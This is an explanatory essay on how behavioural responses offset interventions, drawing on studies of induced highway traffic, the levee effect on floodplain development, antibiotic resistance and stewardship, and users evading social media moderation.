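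Traffic models omit this effect even though it has long been known. Duranton and Turner trace studies of the new traffic on improved roads back to 1947, and Downs published his law in 1962. According to Handy and Volker, the first models were meant to show how much highway a region would need to keep congestion acceptable. For that purpose, it must have seemed natural to treat the number of trips as fixed and calculate how many lanes they required.

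### Five Californian reviews

*Induced Vehicle Travel in the Environmental Review Process* (Volker, Lee and Handy, 2020) examined the environmental reviews of five Californian highway expansions. Two of the reviews never mentioned induced travel, and another two analysed it in detail only in replies to comments. Three included an estimate of the extra driving. All three estimates were lower than the researchers' own, and two were about a tenth as large, according to their brief *Environmental Reviews Fail to Accurately Analyze Induced Vehicle Travel* (2021).

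The two silent reviews are clear cases of omission, whatever the true size of the effect. The other three are harder to judge, because the researchers did not compare the estimates with traffic counts. They used a calculator that they and colleagues had built, which works roughly like this:

extra driving = existing driving × (added lane-miles / existing lane-miles) × elasticity

If a county's highways have 1,000 lane-miles and carry 5 billion vehicle-miles a year, adding 20 lane-miles at an elasticity of 1 would increase driving by 2%, or 100 million vehicle-miles a year. This estimate can be no more accurate than the elasticity, which is an average over many roads. Two of the three reviews with estimates, for US 101 and State Route 1, also concerned carpool lanes. Handy and Volker think carpool lanes may induce as much driving as ordinary lanes, but there is less evidence for this.

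Even so, errors in the benchmark probably don't explain a tenfold gap. If the calculator assumed an elasticity of 1 and the true value was Cervero's 0.4, its estimates would be two and a half times what they should be, and the two lowest official figures would still be only a quarter of the corrected estimates. Five projects are too few to show how common such underestimates were, and the reviews predate a change in the rules. Since 2020, Caltrans, the state's transport department, has required an analysis of induced travel for projects that add capacity, according to UC ITS's *Improving Induced Travel Demand Forecasting for Different Road Types*.

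The elasticities have become more important as a result, and Caltrans is having them checked. Its *Updated Estimates of Induced Travel Demand from Roadway Expansions* (2026) describes a project to adjust them for local conditions, which is due to finish at the end of November 2026. Traffic counts on the finished roads would test the five reviews more directly, but someone would still have to estimate how much traffic there would have been without the new lanes.

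## Do levees draw people and property into the path of floods?

A levee is a bank, usually of earth, that keeps a river off the land behind it unless the water rises higher than the engineers planned for. Builders like level, dry land beside a river, so a new levee can attract houses and factories much as a new lane on a road attracts cars. Unlike extra traffic, which slows a road every day, the extra buildings do no visible harm until a flood gets past the levee, perhaps decades later.

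In the 1930s the geographer Gilbert White reviewed flood-control proposals for the US government and found that almost all of them relied on dams, levees and channel works. In his dissertation, *Human Adjustment to Floods*, published in 1945, he wrote that floods are "acts of God" but "flood losses are largely acts of man", because people had chosen to settle on flood plains. Kates (2011), in *Gilbert F. White*, lists the eight kinds of adjustment that White wanted governments to consider. Levees, reservoirs and channel works together were only one kind. Others included sturdier buildings, insurance, and keeping low ground for uses that lose little in a flood. White did not oppose levees. He cited New Orleans, where people went about their business while the river stood high above the streets, as a wise adjustment.

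In 1958 a team led by White at the University of Chicago published a study of how towns had spread over flood plains since 1936, when Congress adopted a national flood-control policy. The government had spent about $4 billion on flood control in that time, but average yearly losses were still rising almost as fast as before. According to the magazine Resources, the team found that developers moved onto flood plains even before work began on the projects meant to protect them. It called the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds federal levees, "one of the major real estate developers in the country", though an unwitting one.

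Rising losses alone don't show that levees attracted the buildings. White recalled in an interview (Reuss 1993, *Water Resources People and Issues*) that the national loss figures were poor, so his team had looked at how people were using the land. *A Unified National Program for Managing Flood Losses* (Task Force on Federal Flood Control Policy 1966) described small towns, suburbs and seaside resorts that had spread over flood plains with no protection, although some builders may have expected a levee later.

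Other cases in the task force's report, which White oversaw as chairman, look more like a response to protection. After new reservoirs partly protected Chattanooga, the city expanded onto lower ground that was still exposed to floods. People in Kansas City were too confident in their old levees, and when a flood overtopped them in 1951, the city suffered the heaviest flood loss the country had seen.

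### When new buildings cancel the benefit

Suppose $100 million of property stands on a flood plain with a 1-in-20 chance of flooding each year, and a flood would destroy all of it. A levee cuts the chance to 1 in 100. People then build behind it until the property is worth $500 million.

| | Property exposed | Chance of flood each year | Average yearly loss | Loss in one flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
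| Before the levee | $100 million | 1 in 20 | $5 million | $100 million |
| With the levee, no new building | $100 million | 1 in 100 | $1 million | $100 million |
| With the levee and new building | $500 million | 1 in 100 | $5 million | $500 million |

The average yearly loss is now the same as before the levee was built, an offset of 100%, and any further growth would raise the loss above that level. The town has also exchanged fairly frequent $100 million floods for rare $500 million floods, which may be harder to recover from.

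A rare, large flood can also kill many people at once. *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* describes Char Jabbar, a village in what is now Bangladesh, where new levees in 1964 encouraged many people to move in. In November 1970 a cyclone sent water over the levees, and about 6,000 people died.

The table blames the levee for all of the new building, which is seldom fair. Suppose the town would have grown to $300 million anyway. Without the levee it would now lose $15 million a year. With the levee but no extra growth it would lose $3 million, so the fixed-behaviour estimate is a saving of $12 million. The actual loss is $5 million, a saving of $10 million, and the offset is:

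1 − 10/12 ≈ 17%

The levee has worked fairly well, even though a before-and-after comparison would show a $5 million loss both times. White's team had the same problem with the national figures, because the United States was growing quickly with or without levees.

### How much faster do people build behind a levee?

To separate a levee's effect from growth that would have happened anyway, researchers need to compare places that got a levee with similar places that did not. Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, compared the change in the pace of homebuilding after a levee was built with the change in areas without one. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of lasting differences between the places and of trends they share. New levees raised the rate of residential development by more than 50%, an effect that could last for decades but faded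 over time.

As with highways, planners may build levees where they already expect growth, which would exaggerate the estimated effect. But if developers build before the levee is finished, as White's team saw them do, the comparison will leave out part of the response.

A 50% increase in the *rate* of building raises exposure by much less than 50% if most of the houses are already there. If an area would have gained 20% more houses without a levee and gains 30% with one, it ends up with about 8% more houses than it would have had. If the levee cuts the yearly risk of flooding from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100, those extra houses offset about 2% of the reduction in expected damage. Even if the land was empty when the levee was built, exposure would be 50% higher and the offset would be 12.5%. This levee would backfire only if it made exposure more than five times as high as it would have been without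 it.

The same growth would cancel far more of a weaker levee's benefit. These calculations also treat all houses as equal in value and leave out shops and factories. Still, on this evidence, the typical American levee probably prevents a good deal more damage than it adds by attracting new buildings.

*Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses about 70 years of annual land-use maps to study thousands of levee systems. After construction, urban land expanded 62% faster than before on the protected flood plains and 29% faster in the surrounding counties. The rate on the flood plains was therefore about a quarter higher than if it had also risen by 29% (1.62/1.29 ≈ 1.26).

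That is a smaller effect than Georgic and Klaiber's, but one study measures the spread of urban land and the other measures new housing. A county is also a rough comparison, since much of its land may be steep or far from any town. The effect varied widely around the average. It was stronger in the central and western states, and in some counties urban growth slowed after the levee was built.

### Insurance and preparedness

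People behind a levee may also prepare less for a flood. Vinnakota and Ziff (2023), in *Levees*, used the completion dates of 165 American levees to estimate how protection affects whether households buy flood insurance. The number with a policy fell by 20% after construction.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) must accredit a completed levee as meeting its standards before federal flood insurance gets cheaper or the requirement for many mortgage holders in high-risk zones to buy it is relaxed. The study found no further change in insurance after accreditation, perhaps because lower prices attracted some buyers while the looser requirement let others drop out. The 20% fall therefore seems to come from what people thought about the risk.

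If a levee cuts the chance of a flood by four-fifths and the price of insurance stays the same, insurance becomes a worse bargain, and a well-informed owner might reasonably cancel it. But a house with a 1-in-100 chance of flooding each year has about a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage. Vinnakota and Ziff cite earlier interviews in which homeowners behind levees misunderstood this remaining risk, so some of the cancellations were probably mistakes.

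### What 56 studies can prove

In *When risk reduction backfires*, Fusinato, Kobiyama and Madruga de Brito (2026) reviewed 56 case studies of the levee effect and of similar responses to other protective measures, such as insurance. They judged that 69.6% of the studies presented conclusive evidence of such an effect and that 5.4% found it absent or mitigated.

The share of case studies that find the levee effect is weak evidence of how common it is, because researchers tend to look for it where they already suspect it. The reviewers also point out that 42.9% of the studies measured only exposure. They argue that more people or buildings in a protected area cannot by themselves confirm the effect, because residents may also have become better prepared or more aware of the danger.

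The percentages correspond to 39 studies with conclusive evidence and 24 that measured only exposure. Those add up to 63, but there were only 56 studies, so at least seven must be in both groups. By the reviewers' own standard, these should not have counted as conclusive.

Their standard is sensible for deciding whether a levee has increased overall risk, but it is stricter than necessary for showing that people responded to the levee. A well-designed comparison of exposure is enough to show a response. A count of houses with no comparison area can't establish either a response or an increase in overall risk.

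### Can building rules stop the growth?

Ding, Lin and colleagues found that the levee effect has reversed since the late 1970s, and think regulation may be the reason. The timing fits, since Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program in 1968 and federal policy gradually moved from holding back water towards managing the damage. But Bradt and Aldy (2023), in *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience*, show that the Corps's levee building peaked in the 1960s. Later levees were fewer and may have been built in different kinds of places, so regulation might not explain the whole change.

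It is also unclear how far the rules apply behind a levee. Larry Buss, who chaired a Corps committee on flood-proofing, says in the 2008 article *Unnatural Disaster* that floodplain management stops once a levee meets the insurance programme's requirements, and that builders can then proceed as if the flood plain no longer existed. If so, regulation would be an unlikely explanation for slower growth behind levees. However, Vinnakota and Ziff report that only 17% of the levees in the national database are accredited as meeting those requirements, so the restrictions may well still apply behind many of the others.

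There is stronger evidence that Americans now build less on flood plains in general. Grist's *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows* (2024) describes a national survey of construction from 2001 to 2019. Developers built 844,000 homes on flood plains in those years, fewer than if they had chosen among the available plots at random. The same was true in more than three-quarters of the places studied. Most of the floodplain building was in Florida and Louisiana.

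A companion study of 500 towns in New Jersey attributes the avoidance of flood plains more to local government than to people's own wariness of floods. More than 120 of the towns had stopped all building on their flood plains through ordinary measures such as zoning changes and refused permits.

Rules like these generally apply only inside the flood zones on FEMA's maps, so they could push new building to just outside those zones. Sanchez, Lawrimore and colleagues (2024), in *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain*, looked for this in 2,330 counties and found that 24% of all developed land lay within 250 metres of the mapped zones. Buildings, roads and other development covered 15% of that strip, compared with 6% of the land inside the zones and 4% of the land more than two kilometres away.

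The researchers' own growth figures give little support to their view that this cluster is evidence of a false sense of safety created by the maps. If the maps had pushed development to the edge, the nearest strip should have grown faster than land farther out. Its developed area grew by 18% between 2001 and 2019, while growth at all distances outside the zones was between 17% and 20%. Many American towns grew up beside rivers long before anyone drew a flood map, which could explain the cluster just as well. Inside the zones, development grew by only 13%, as one would expect if the rules were discouraging it.

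Whatever drew people to the area just outside the mapped flood zone, buildings there can still flood. When Hurricane Florence struck Beaufort County, North Carolina, in 2018, 23% of the buildings that flooded were in the 250-metre strip just outside the zone.

### What flood engineers knew

The general warning dates back to at least 1891, when the natural scientist WJ McGee, after surveying American flood plains, complained that as the population grew, people had "rushed into" the path of floods instead of escaping it. White discussed the settlement of flood plains with colleagues in the Corps while he was writing his dissertation. But he told Reuss that before the Chicago studies, people suspected losses were rising despite flood control and had no solid evidence. Francis Murphy, a Corps employee who did one of those studies on an Army research fellowship, told White that some people in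 his office thought he was wasting his time.

According to the Task Force on Federal Flood Control Policy, the planners of 1936 expected levees and reservoirs to reduce the number of damaging floods in areas that were already built up. They were right, but their plan also assumed that land use would not change, and it did. This looks more like omission than ignorance, because the possibility of such change was known, although nobody had measured it.

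Thirty years later, calculations of a project's benefits had come to count new development as a benefit. The 1936 act, now part of the U.S. Code (1936), allowed federal flood-control works if the benefits "to whomsoever they may accrue" exceeded the costs. In 1941 the Corps justified its projects mainly by the existing property they would protect, but the task force found that by 1965 most of the claimed benefits came from future development.

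The task force accepted that some building on flood plains was worthwhile even after allowing for the floods. It objected that planners counted the gains from it without checking whether the same buildings could go somewhere else. If a factory would earn $1 million a year behind the levee and $900,000 on higher ground, the levee adds $100,000 a year at most.

Planners also claimed credit for reducing flood damage to buildings that did not exist yet, which is reasonable only if the buildings would have gone up anyway. Suppose the levee attracted all $400 million of the new property in the town in the table. Those buildings would lose an average of $20 million a year without protection, and they lose $4 million with it. Planners could therefore credit the levee with preventing $16 million of damage a year. But the buildings would not be there without the levee, so it has added $4 million a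 year to flood losses. Counting the response to the levee as a benefit in this way is worse than leaving it out of the calculation.

The task force recommended that agencies report a project's benefits to existing buildings separately from its benefits to future ones, to show how much of the project's justification depended on buildings that did not exist yet. This mattered because federal taxpayers paid much of the cost of protection, while state and local governments controlled construction on the protected land.

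In a rough check of more recent projects, Bradt and Aldy used repeat sales of the same homes to estimate that levees the Corps built after 1990 raised the value of protected homes by about 3%. The Corps aims for projects with benefits of at least two and a half times their costs, but most of the projects whose costs the researchers could find had cost more than their measured benefits. The researchers conclude that either the Corps overestimates benefits or something other than economics drives the decision to build.

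Part of that shortfall comes from the physical effects of levees rather than from how people respond to them. A levee can push floodwater onto neighbouring land, and homes there lost about 1% of their value. Those losses offset almost three-quarters of the total gains to protected homes. The study leaves out benefits to the regional economy, so some projects may have been better investments than they appear.

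## If antibiotic resistance was foreseen, why was it not prevented?

Doctors had less of an excuse with antibiotics than flood engineers had with levees, since the engineers could say that nobody had measured how people settled behind them. In 1940, months before the Oxford team developing penicillin treated its first patient, two of its members reported that an enzyme from the bacterium *E. coli* could destroy the drug, as Hunt and Kates recount in *A Brief History of Antimicrobial Resistance* (2024).

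Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, gave the best-known warning in his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin* (1945). He advised, "If you use penicillin, use enough," and illustrated the danger with a hypothetical Mr. X, who buys the drug for a sore throat and takes too little. His streptococci become resistant, he infects his wife, and she dies of a pneumonia that penicillin no longer cures.

Fleming's warning was narrower than people now tend to remember. He worried about ignorant patients who took too little penicillin, and said nothing about doctors who prescribed it too often. He also thought chemists might alter the drug to remove all its disadvantages.

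Mary Barber, a British bacteriologist who had found resistant staphylococci in the 1940s, gave a warning closer to what happened. In 1948 she wrote that "widespread and often indiscriminate use", particularly to prevent infections, was threatening penicillin's reputation. Six years later the American doctors Allen Hussar and Howard Holley rejected the excuse that patients demanded the drug, arguing that patients asked for penicillin shots because doctors had been handing them out so freely. By the mid-1950s, published warnings had covered the bacteria, the patients and the prescribers, so it is hard to blame ignorance for the failure to prevent resistance.

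### How bacteria respond

Fleming spoke of a weak dose "educating" microbes to resist penicillin. Milislav Demerec showed in 1948 that resistance arises through random mutations, which the drug favours but does not cause.

Suppose an infection contains a billion bacteria, of which 100 happen to be resistant. A course of penicillin kills all but ten of the rest. This raises the resistant share from one in ten million to ten in eleven. The patient's immune system will often kill the survivors. If it doesn't, the 100 resistant ones need about 23 doublings to become a billion, which fast-growing bacteria can manage within a day.

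Fleming's advice therefore solves only part of the problem. A full dose can kill slightly resistant bacteria, but it favours any that are fully resistant, even if the patient never needed the drug. People have to use antibiotics less often as well as in full doses.

The early warnings also left out the spread of resistance from one bacterium to another. In the early 1960s researchers in Japan showed that bacteria can pass on resistance, even to other species, through small pieces of DNA called plasmids. A harmless gut bacterium can pass its resistance to one that causes disease. One plasmid can also carry resistance genes for several drugs, so using any one of those drugs favours bacteria that resist them all.

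Tuberculosis researchers made a different mistake. According to Hunt and Kates, they expected resistance mutations to weaken the bacterium and so keep resistant disease largely confined to people who had already been treated. But resistant tuberculosis spreads from person to person, and by 2012 nearly 4% of new tuberculosis infections were resistant to the two most important drugs.

There was some real ignorance, but it can't explain much of what happened after about 1963, when the plasmid research was in print. In 1966 an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* warned that without drastic action doctors might find themselves back in a "preantibiotic Middle Ages", but governments and doctors did rather little for the next fifteen years.

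### Who gains from a prescription?

When a doctor prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic, the patient leaves satisfied and may feel safer. Most of the harm falls on people neither of them will meet, whose infections will be harder to treat. The economists' defence of behavioural responses is therefore weak here.

Drug companies had their own reasons to encourage antibiotic use. A Boston Review essay on *The Antibiotic Era*, a book by the physician and historian Scott Podolsky, describes how the price of penicillin collapsed when production outgrew demand. In 1950 Pfizer's president, John McKeen, told financial analysts that making penicillin was a way to "lose your shirt in a hurry", and that the profit was in new antibiotics that no other firm could sell. Companies soon had such drugs in the tetracyclines, which work against a wider range of bacteria. In 1953 McKeen said that Pfizer had expanded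 sales quickly "only by using vigorous promotional techniques".

Firms also began to sell fixed combinations of existing antibiotics. Henry Welch, who ran the antibiotics division of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), promoted one such combination, Sigmamycin, while he co-owned the leading antibiotics journal. Maxwell Finland, an infectious-disease specialist at Harvard, complained that much of the evidence for these products sounded like testimonials. Welch replied that Finland's concerns risked being "entirely academic" to ordinary doctors, who had no laboratory to help them.

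Congress sided with the specialists in 1962 and strengthened the FDA's power to judge whether drugs worked. The agency eventually forced most of the combinations off the market, but it had no power over doctors who prescribed approved antibiotics for colds. Podolsky concludes that "no one had been empowered" to stop this. When specialists urged restraint in the 1970s, many American general practitioners dismissed it as advice from an ivory tower.

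The general practitioners had a point. A doctor who can't tell quickly whether an infection is bacterial has to guess, and wrongly withholding an antibiotic can do more immediate harm than wrongly giving one. Testing is still poor in much of the world. WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026) reports that only 36% of countries have a national reference laboratory equipped to test for the main resistant bacteria and fungi.

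### Waiting for the next drug

Between 1945 and the early 1960s, most people in the field accepted that bacteria would become resistant and expected industry to stay ahead of them, which made resistance a reason to buy the next drug. At a 1953 symposium on antibiotics, Welch's business partner Félix Martí-Ibañez described the researcher's task as "to forge a new sword against each new shield".

Expecting new antibiotics to keep arriving was reasonable at the time. Chloramphenicol and the tetracyclines had arrived by the early 1950s, followed by erythromycin and, around 1960, methicillin, which chemists had designed to work against resistant staphylococci. This optimism also made delay seem low-risk. When the World Health Organization (WHO) gathered a small group of experts in 1959, they got stuck on how a laboratory should define "resistance", and the WHO took no leading role in monitoring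 it for several decades.

Hunt and Kates agree that until the middle of the century, companies generally developed new antibiotics as fast as bacteria became resistant to the old ones. Then discovery slowed, partly because companies were investing elsewhere. Cancer and heart disease were replacing infections as causes of death, and antibiotics were less profitable. A patient may take a heart drug for decades but an antibiotic for only a week. Doctors also try to keep a new antibiotic in reserve to delay resistance, which reduces what the drug earns.

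The optimists had allowed for bacteria becoming resistant, but they assumed drug companies would keep inventing antibiotics whether or not it was profitable. That assumption, together with the failure to restrain prescribing, looks like a bigger error than anything they got wrong about the biology.

Governments have since tried to improve the incentives. In 2012 the United States gave makers of certain new antibiotics five extra years without competition. This makes each sale more profitable, but the company still earns more if doctors prescribe more. Some economists and health-policy researchers want to separate payment from the volume sold. That would remove the incentive to sell more, but someone would have to decide how much an antibiotic kept in reserve is worth.

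### Britain's ban on growth promoters

From the early 1950s, farmers gave healthy animals low doses of antibiotics to make them grow faster. Low doses and crowded conditions favour resistant bacteria. In the 1960s, E. S. Anderson, at a public laboratory in London, reported that resistant *Salmonella* seemed to be spreading from farm animals to people.

The British government's Swann report of 1969 led to a ban on using medically important antibiotics, such as penicillin and the tetracyclines, to promote growth. But vets could still prescribe these drugs to treat disease, and could prescribe more than the animals needed. This is *displacement*, the movement of a banned activity to another place or form.

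Suppose farmers stopped using 100 tonnes of antibiotics a year to promote growth, but vets then prescribed 60 tonnes more than before. Total use would fall by only 40 tonnes because the extra prescriptions would offset 60% of the cut. The Swann report had a limited effect in Britain and in the other European countries that followed it, but it is unclear how much of the shortfall was due to this shift to prescriptions.

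In the United States, farming interests and doubts about the danger to people prevented a similar ban in the 1960s and 1970s. Hunt and Kates report that American agriculture still bought 11 million kilograms of antimicrobials in 2021, 54% of which belonged to classes that matter in human medicine.

### What restraint has achieved

Scandinavian countries had started earlier and gone further. From the 1940s, Norway approved a new drug only if it met a medical need, which kept the number of antibiotics on the market low. Sweden stopped using antibiotics as growth promoters in 1986 and Denmark in 1999, and the European Union banned the practice in 2006.

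Danish vets prescribed more antibiotics for young pigs after the ban on growth promoters, but an international panel that reviewed the policy for the WHO in 2002 found that total antibiotic use on Danish farms had fallen by more than half since 1994. A ban can evidently reduce total use even when it leads vets to prescribe more.

Finland provides one of the clearest results on how prescribing affects resistance. In the early 1990s, national guidelines recommended that doctors prescribe fewer macrolides, the family that includes erythromycin, and use fell by about 40%. Helena Seppälä and colleagues reported in 1997 that the share of group A streptococci resistant to erythromycin then dropped from 16.5% in 1992 to 8.6% in 1996. There was no comparison country, so a resistant strain may have been dying out anyway, but the timing is what one would expect if the guidelines worked.

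England's recent experience is less encouraging. Health services now call the effort to avoid unnecessary antibiotics *stewardship*, and UK Health Security Agency's *Over 400 antibiotic-resistant infections each week in 2025* (2026) gives results for both use and resistance:

| England | 2019 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic use in the National Health Service (NHS), in standard daily doses per 1,000 people per day | 17.8 | 15.9 | −10.7% |
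| Reported resistant bloodstream infections | 18,086 | 21,129 | +16.8% |

Patients who can't get antibiotics from the NHS might buy them through a private doctor, and the NHS figure excludes private prescriptions. Pharmacies dispensed 0.48 daily doses per 1,000 people on private prescriptions in 2025. Even if there had been none in 2019, this would offset only about a quarter of the fall in NHS use, so most of the reduction is real.

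The rise in resistant infections doesn't prove that stewardship failed. They might have risen faster without it, and an ageing population gets more bloodstream infections of every kind. The yearly increase slowed from 9.3% in 2024 to 3.2% in 2025. But progress is likely to be slow, because the cut of a tenth in total antibiotic use was much smaller than Finland's cut in one group of drugs. Bacteria can also keep their resistance to one drug as long as doctors use another that the same plasmid protects against. The agency's interim chief medical adviser, Shona Arora, said that the country "can't rely on reducing antibiotic use alone".

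The European Union is also moving away from its goals. *Time to act and not react*, from the EU's disease-control agency (ECDC), lists the targets for 2030, including a 20% cut in human antibiotic use from its 2019 level. Bloodstream infections with *Klebsiella pneumoniae* resistant to carbapenems, antibiotics that doctors keep for serious cases, were supposed to fall by 5%. By 2025 they had risen by an estimated 72%, according to Global Issues' *Patients running out of options as antibiotics stop working against common infections* (2026). Infections with resistant *E. coli* were supposed to fall by 10% but rose by more than 16%.

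A missed target may only show that governments promised more than they were ready to pay for. It doesn't show that anybody expected bacteria not to adapt. WHO found that 173 countries now have a plan against resistance, but only 22% of countries report having both the money and full implementation. Governments that plan for resistance but underfund the plan are closer to disregarding the problem than to being ignorant of it.

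### How many people resistance kills

*Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatric Infections* estimates that resistance directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021. Antibiotics would have saved these people if bacteria had not responded to the drugs by becoming resistant, though the figure doesn't show what share of antibiotics' total benefit was lost. Another 3.6 million people died with resistant infections but may have died even if the bacteria had been susceptible.

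About one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections worldwide was resistant in 2023. Doctors are more likely to send a sample when an infection is severe or treatment has failed, so the share among all infections is probably lower. *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025* adds that resistance rose between 2018 and 2023 in over 40% of the bacterium-drug combinations the WHO tracks, typically by 5% to 15% a year. At those rates, resistance would double in 5 to 14 years. But 48% of countries did not report data for 2023, and about half of those that reported lacked reliable systems.

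Since 1990, deaths from antibiotic resistance have fallen by more than half among children under five, largely thanks to vaccines, infection control and better access to care. Among people over 70 they have risen by 80%, according to *The Global Impact of Bacterial Antimicrobial Resistance*. A vaccine prevents the infection, so it saves lives whether or not the bacteria are resistant, and it gives doctors fewer reasons to prescribe antibiotics.

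Some recent forecasts may have been too alarming. In 2016 a British review led by the economist Jim O'Neill warned of 10 million deaths a year by 2050 unless governments acted. A later study in The Lancet, also assuming that current trends continue, forecasts 1.91 million deaths directly caused by resistance in 2050. Its broader count, of all deaths in which resistant bacteria play a part, is 8.22 million, so much of the gap between the two forecasts comes from how they define a death from resistance.

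## What do users do when a platform bans or labels content?

People on a social media platform can read its rules and look for ways round them. If the platform blocks a word, they can spell it differently, and if it closes their forum, they can open another one elsewhere. Less obviously, when a platform labels some posts as false, readers may start to trust the posts it hasn't labelled.

### New spellings for blocked hashtags

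In February 2012 a Huffington Post writer published an exposé of Tumblr blogs that encouraged extreme thinness. By May, Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr had announced measures against posts that promote eating disorders. Instagram stopped showing search results for some of the hashtags used on such posts, including "thighgap" and "thinspiration". For others, it added warnings and links to sources of help. People could still add the blocked tags to their posts, but nobody could find the posts by searching for those tags.

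In *Thyghgapp* (2016), Stevie Chancellor and colleagues used 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 to study how users responded when Instagram restricted 17 tags. Users largely gave up those tags and invented variant spellings, about 40 per tag on average and 107 for "thighgap". The spellings became more complex over time. The variants attracted 15% to 30% more likes and comments than the original tags, and posts that used them were more likely to deal with self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide.

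The study can't show that the ban "Makes It Worse", as claimed in the headline of Georgia Tech's press release, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help*. If each post drew 30% more likes but a quarter fewer posts appeared, total likes would fall slightly. The people who learned the new spellings were probably the most committed, so their posts may have been darker and more popular even before the ban. The study also couldn't count the people who searched for "thinspiration", found nothing and gave up. Measuring the total effect would require comparison with a similar community that faced no restrictions.

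Gerrard (2018), in *Beyond the hashtag*, found users through their profiles rather than through hashtags. Only 779 of their 2,612 posts on Instagram and Tumblr included any hashtags, so blocking hashtags could affect only a minority of these posts. The users recognised one another by signs such as the target weights in their profiles. Some declared themselves "not-pro-anything", apparently to reassure moderators, and some kept a back-up account in case they lost the main one. Gerrard has no figures from before Instagram's 2012 ban, so the missing hashtags may be an old habit rather than a response to it.

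The platforms also recommended the kind of material they were trying to hide. After Gerrard browsed posts about eating disorders, Pinterest sent an email suggesting "Hip bones, Workout music and other topics you might love".

Gerrard thinks the blocks were probably meant to protect newcomers rather than people already in these groups. By that standard, the blocks could have partly succeeded by driving users to obscure spellings, because a newcomer wouldn't know to search for "thygap". But Munmun De Choudhury, one of Chancellor's co-authors, said a search after the ban brought up dozens of similar tags that Instagram had not blocked. If so, newcomers could have found the variants quite easily.

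### Closing a forum on Reddit

Reddit consists of forums, called subreddits, that users create and run. In 2015 the company closed several for harassment, including r/fatpeoplehate, which had over 150,000 subscribers, and a smaller one devoted to racist abuse. The obvious worry was that their members would take the abuse to the rest of the site.

*You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) examined how members of r/fatpeoplehate and a racist forum behaved after Reddit banned both in 2015. It compared them with similar Reddit users and tracked hate words typical of the two forums. More members than expected stopped using Reddit altogether. Those who stayed cut their use of the hate words by 91% (r/fatpeoplehate) and 81% (the racist forum) relative to the comparison group. Many became more active in other subreddits, but hate speech there did not rise significantly.

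Members of banned subreddits quickly set up replacements such as r/fatpeoplehate2, but Reddit closed these before they could grow.

The word lists came from posts written before the bans, so a member who switched to new insults, much as Instagram users had switched hashtags, would appear to have reformed. Such switching could explain part of the fall, but members would have needed a great deal of new vocabulary to account for all of it. The researchers conclude only that the ban "worked for Reddit", since some users had regrouped on a rival site called Voat.

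### Following two communities off Reddit

Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two communities to the websites they set up after Reddit acted against them. In November 2017, Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who blame their own looks and women for their lack of a partner. In February 2020, it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting there. The researchers compared the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after it.

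| | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate fall in daily posts | 55% | 73% |
| Total posts in the 120 days before | 2.95 million | 358,000 |
| Total posts in the 120 days after | 2.67 million | 411,000 |
| Change in the toxic share of posts, among members traced to the new site | up about 32% | no significant change |

The bans look very effective in the first row, which is the researchers' main result, but much less so in the totals, which come from their description of the data. The new Trump site had only about 10% fewer posts than the old subreddit, and the new incel site had about 15% more than its own predecessor.

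Both pictures are accurate, because activity fell sharply at the move and then grew. On the Trump site, the growth came mainly after the killing of George Floyd in May 2020, which would presumably have set off a surge on Reddit too. r/Incels was growing quickly before the ban. If that trend had continued, it would have averaged about 6,000 posts a day over the next four months, while the trend line for the new site averages about 3,500. If we assume fixed behaviour, the ban should have eliminated all 6,000, so posts on the new site offset nearly 60% of the expected reduction. This estimate assumes that r/Incels would have kept growing in a straight line, and it leaves out members who went elsewhere, such as to the subreddit r/Braincels.

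The Trump community also became more toxic after the move, which offset part of the benefit of its reduced posting. Right after the move, it posted about 45% as much as before. If the toxic share of its posts was 32% higher, the number of toxic posts was still about 40% lower (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.59). But a count of toxic posts may be a poor guide to danger if the worst outcome is violence by a few people. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say they can't tell whether a smaller but more extreme community does less harm.

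The researchers did find evidence against the fear that a ban makes a community's most committed members more active. The average user posted more on the new sites, but that was because the most committed members were the ones who moved. Members the researchers could trace by username generally posted less than they had on Reddit, and the most active quarter cut their posting to about a quarter of its old level. Fewer newcomers joined. The researchers therefore advise platforms to ban such a community early, before it has enough members to survive a move.

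In both cases the forum's leaders organised the move to a single new site. Members may scatter more when nobody organises a move, or when several platforms act against the same movement, as they did against QAnon groups after the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021.

### False headlines without a warning

After the 2016 US election, Facebook began marking some false stories as "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested how such warnings affect stories without them. They showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw warnings on half of the false headlines, and the other group saw no warnings.

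Without warnings, participants rated the accuracy of false headlines at 0.220 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. When some false headlines carried warnings, the average fell to 0.187 for those headlines and rose to 0.229 for the unmarked ones. The researchers estimated that the rise was about a third as large as the fall. Participants also rated true headlines as slightly more accurate, which is a benefit.

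Trusting an unmarked headline more can be rational when other headlines carry warnings. Suppose that half of all headlines are true, and that fact-checkers examine a random half and never make a mistake. Out of 100 headlines, 25 false ones get a warning. Of the 75 that don't, 50 are true, so a sensible reader's confidence in an unmarked headline rises from 50% to 67%. Average belief in the false headlines still falls, from 50% to 33%, because readers reject the half that carry a warning.

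But suppose readers think fact-checkers examine half of all headlines when they examine only 5%. Then 95% of false headlines carry no warning, readers give each of these a 67% chance of being true, and average belief in false headlines rises to about 63%. In this simple model, warnings backfire only if readers overestimate how much the fact-checkers cover. That mistake is quite likely, since 21.5% of the participants the researchers asked thought the unmarked headlines had passed a check.

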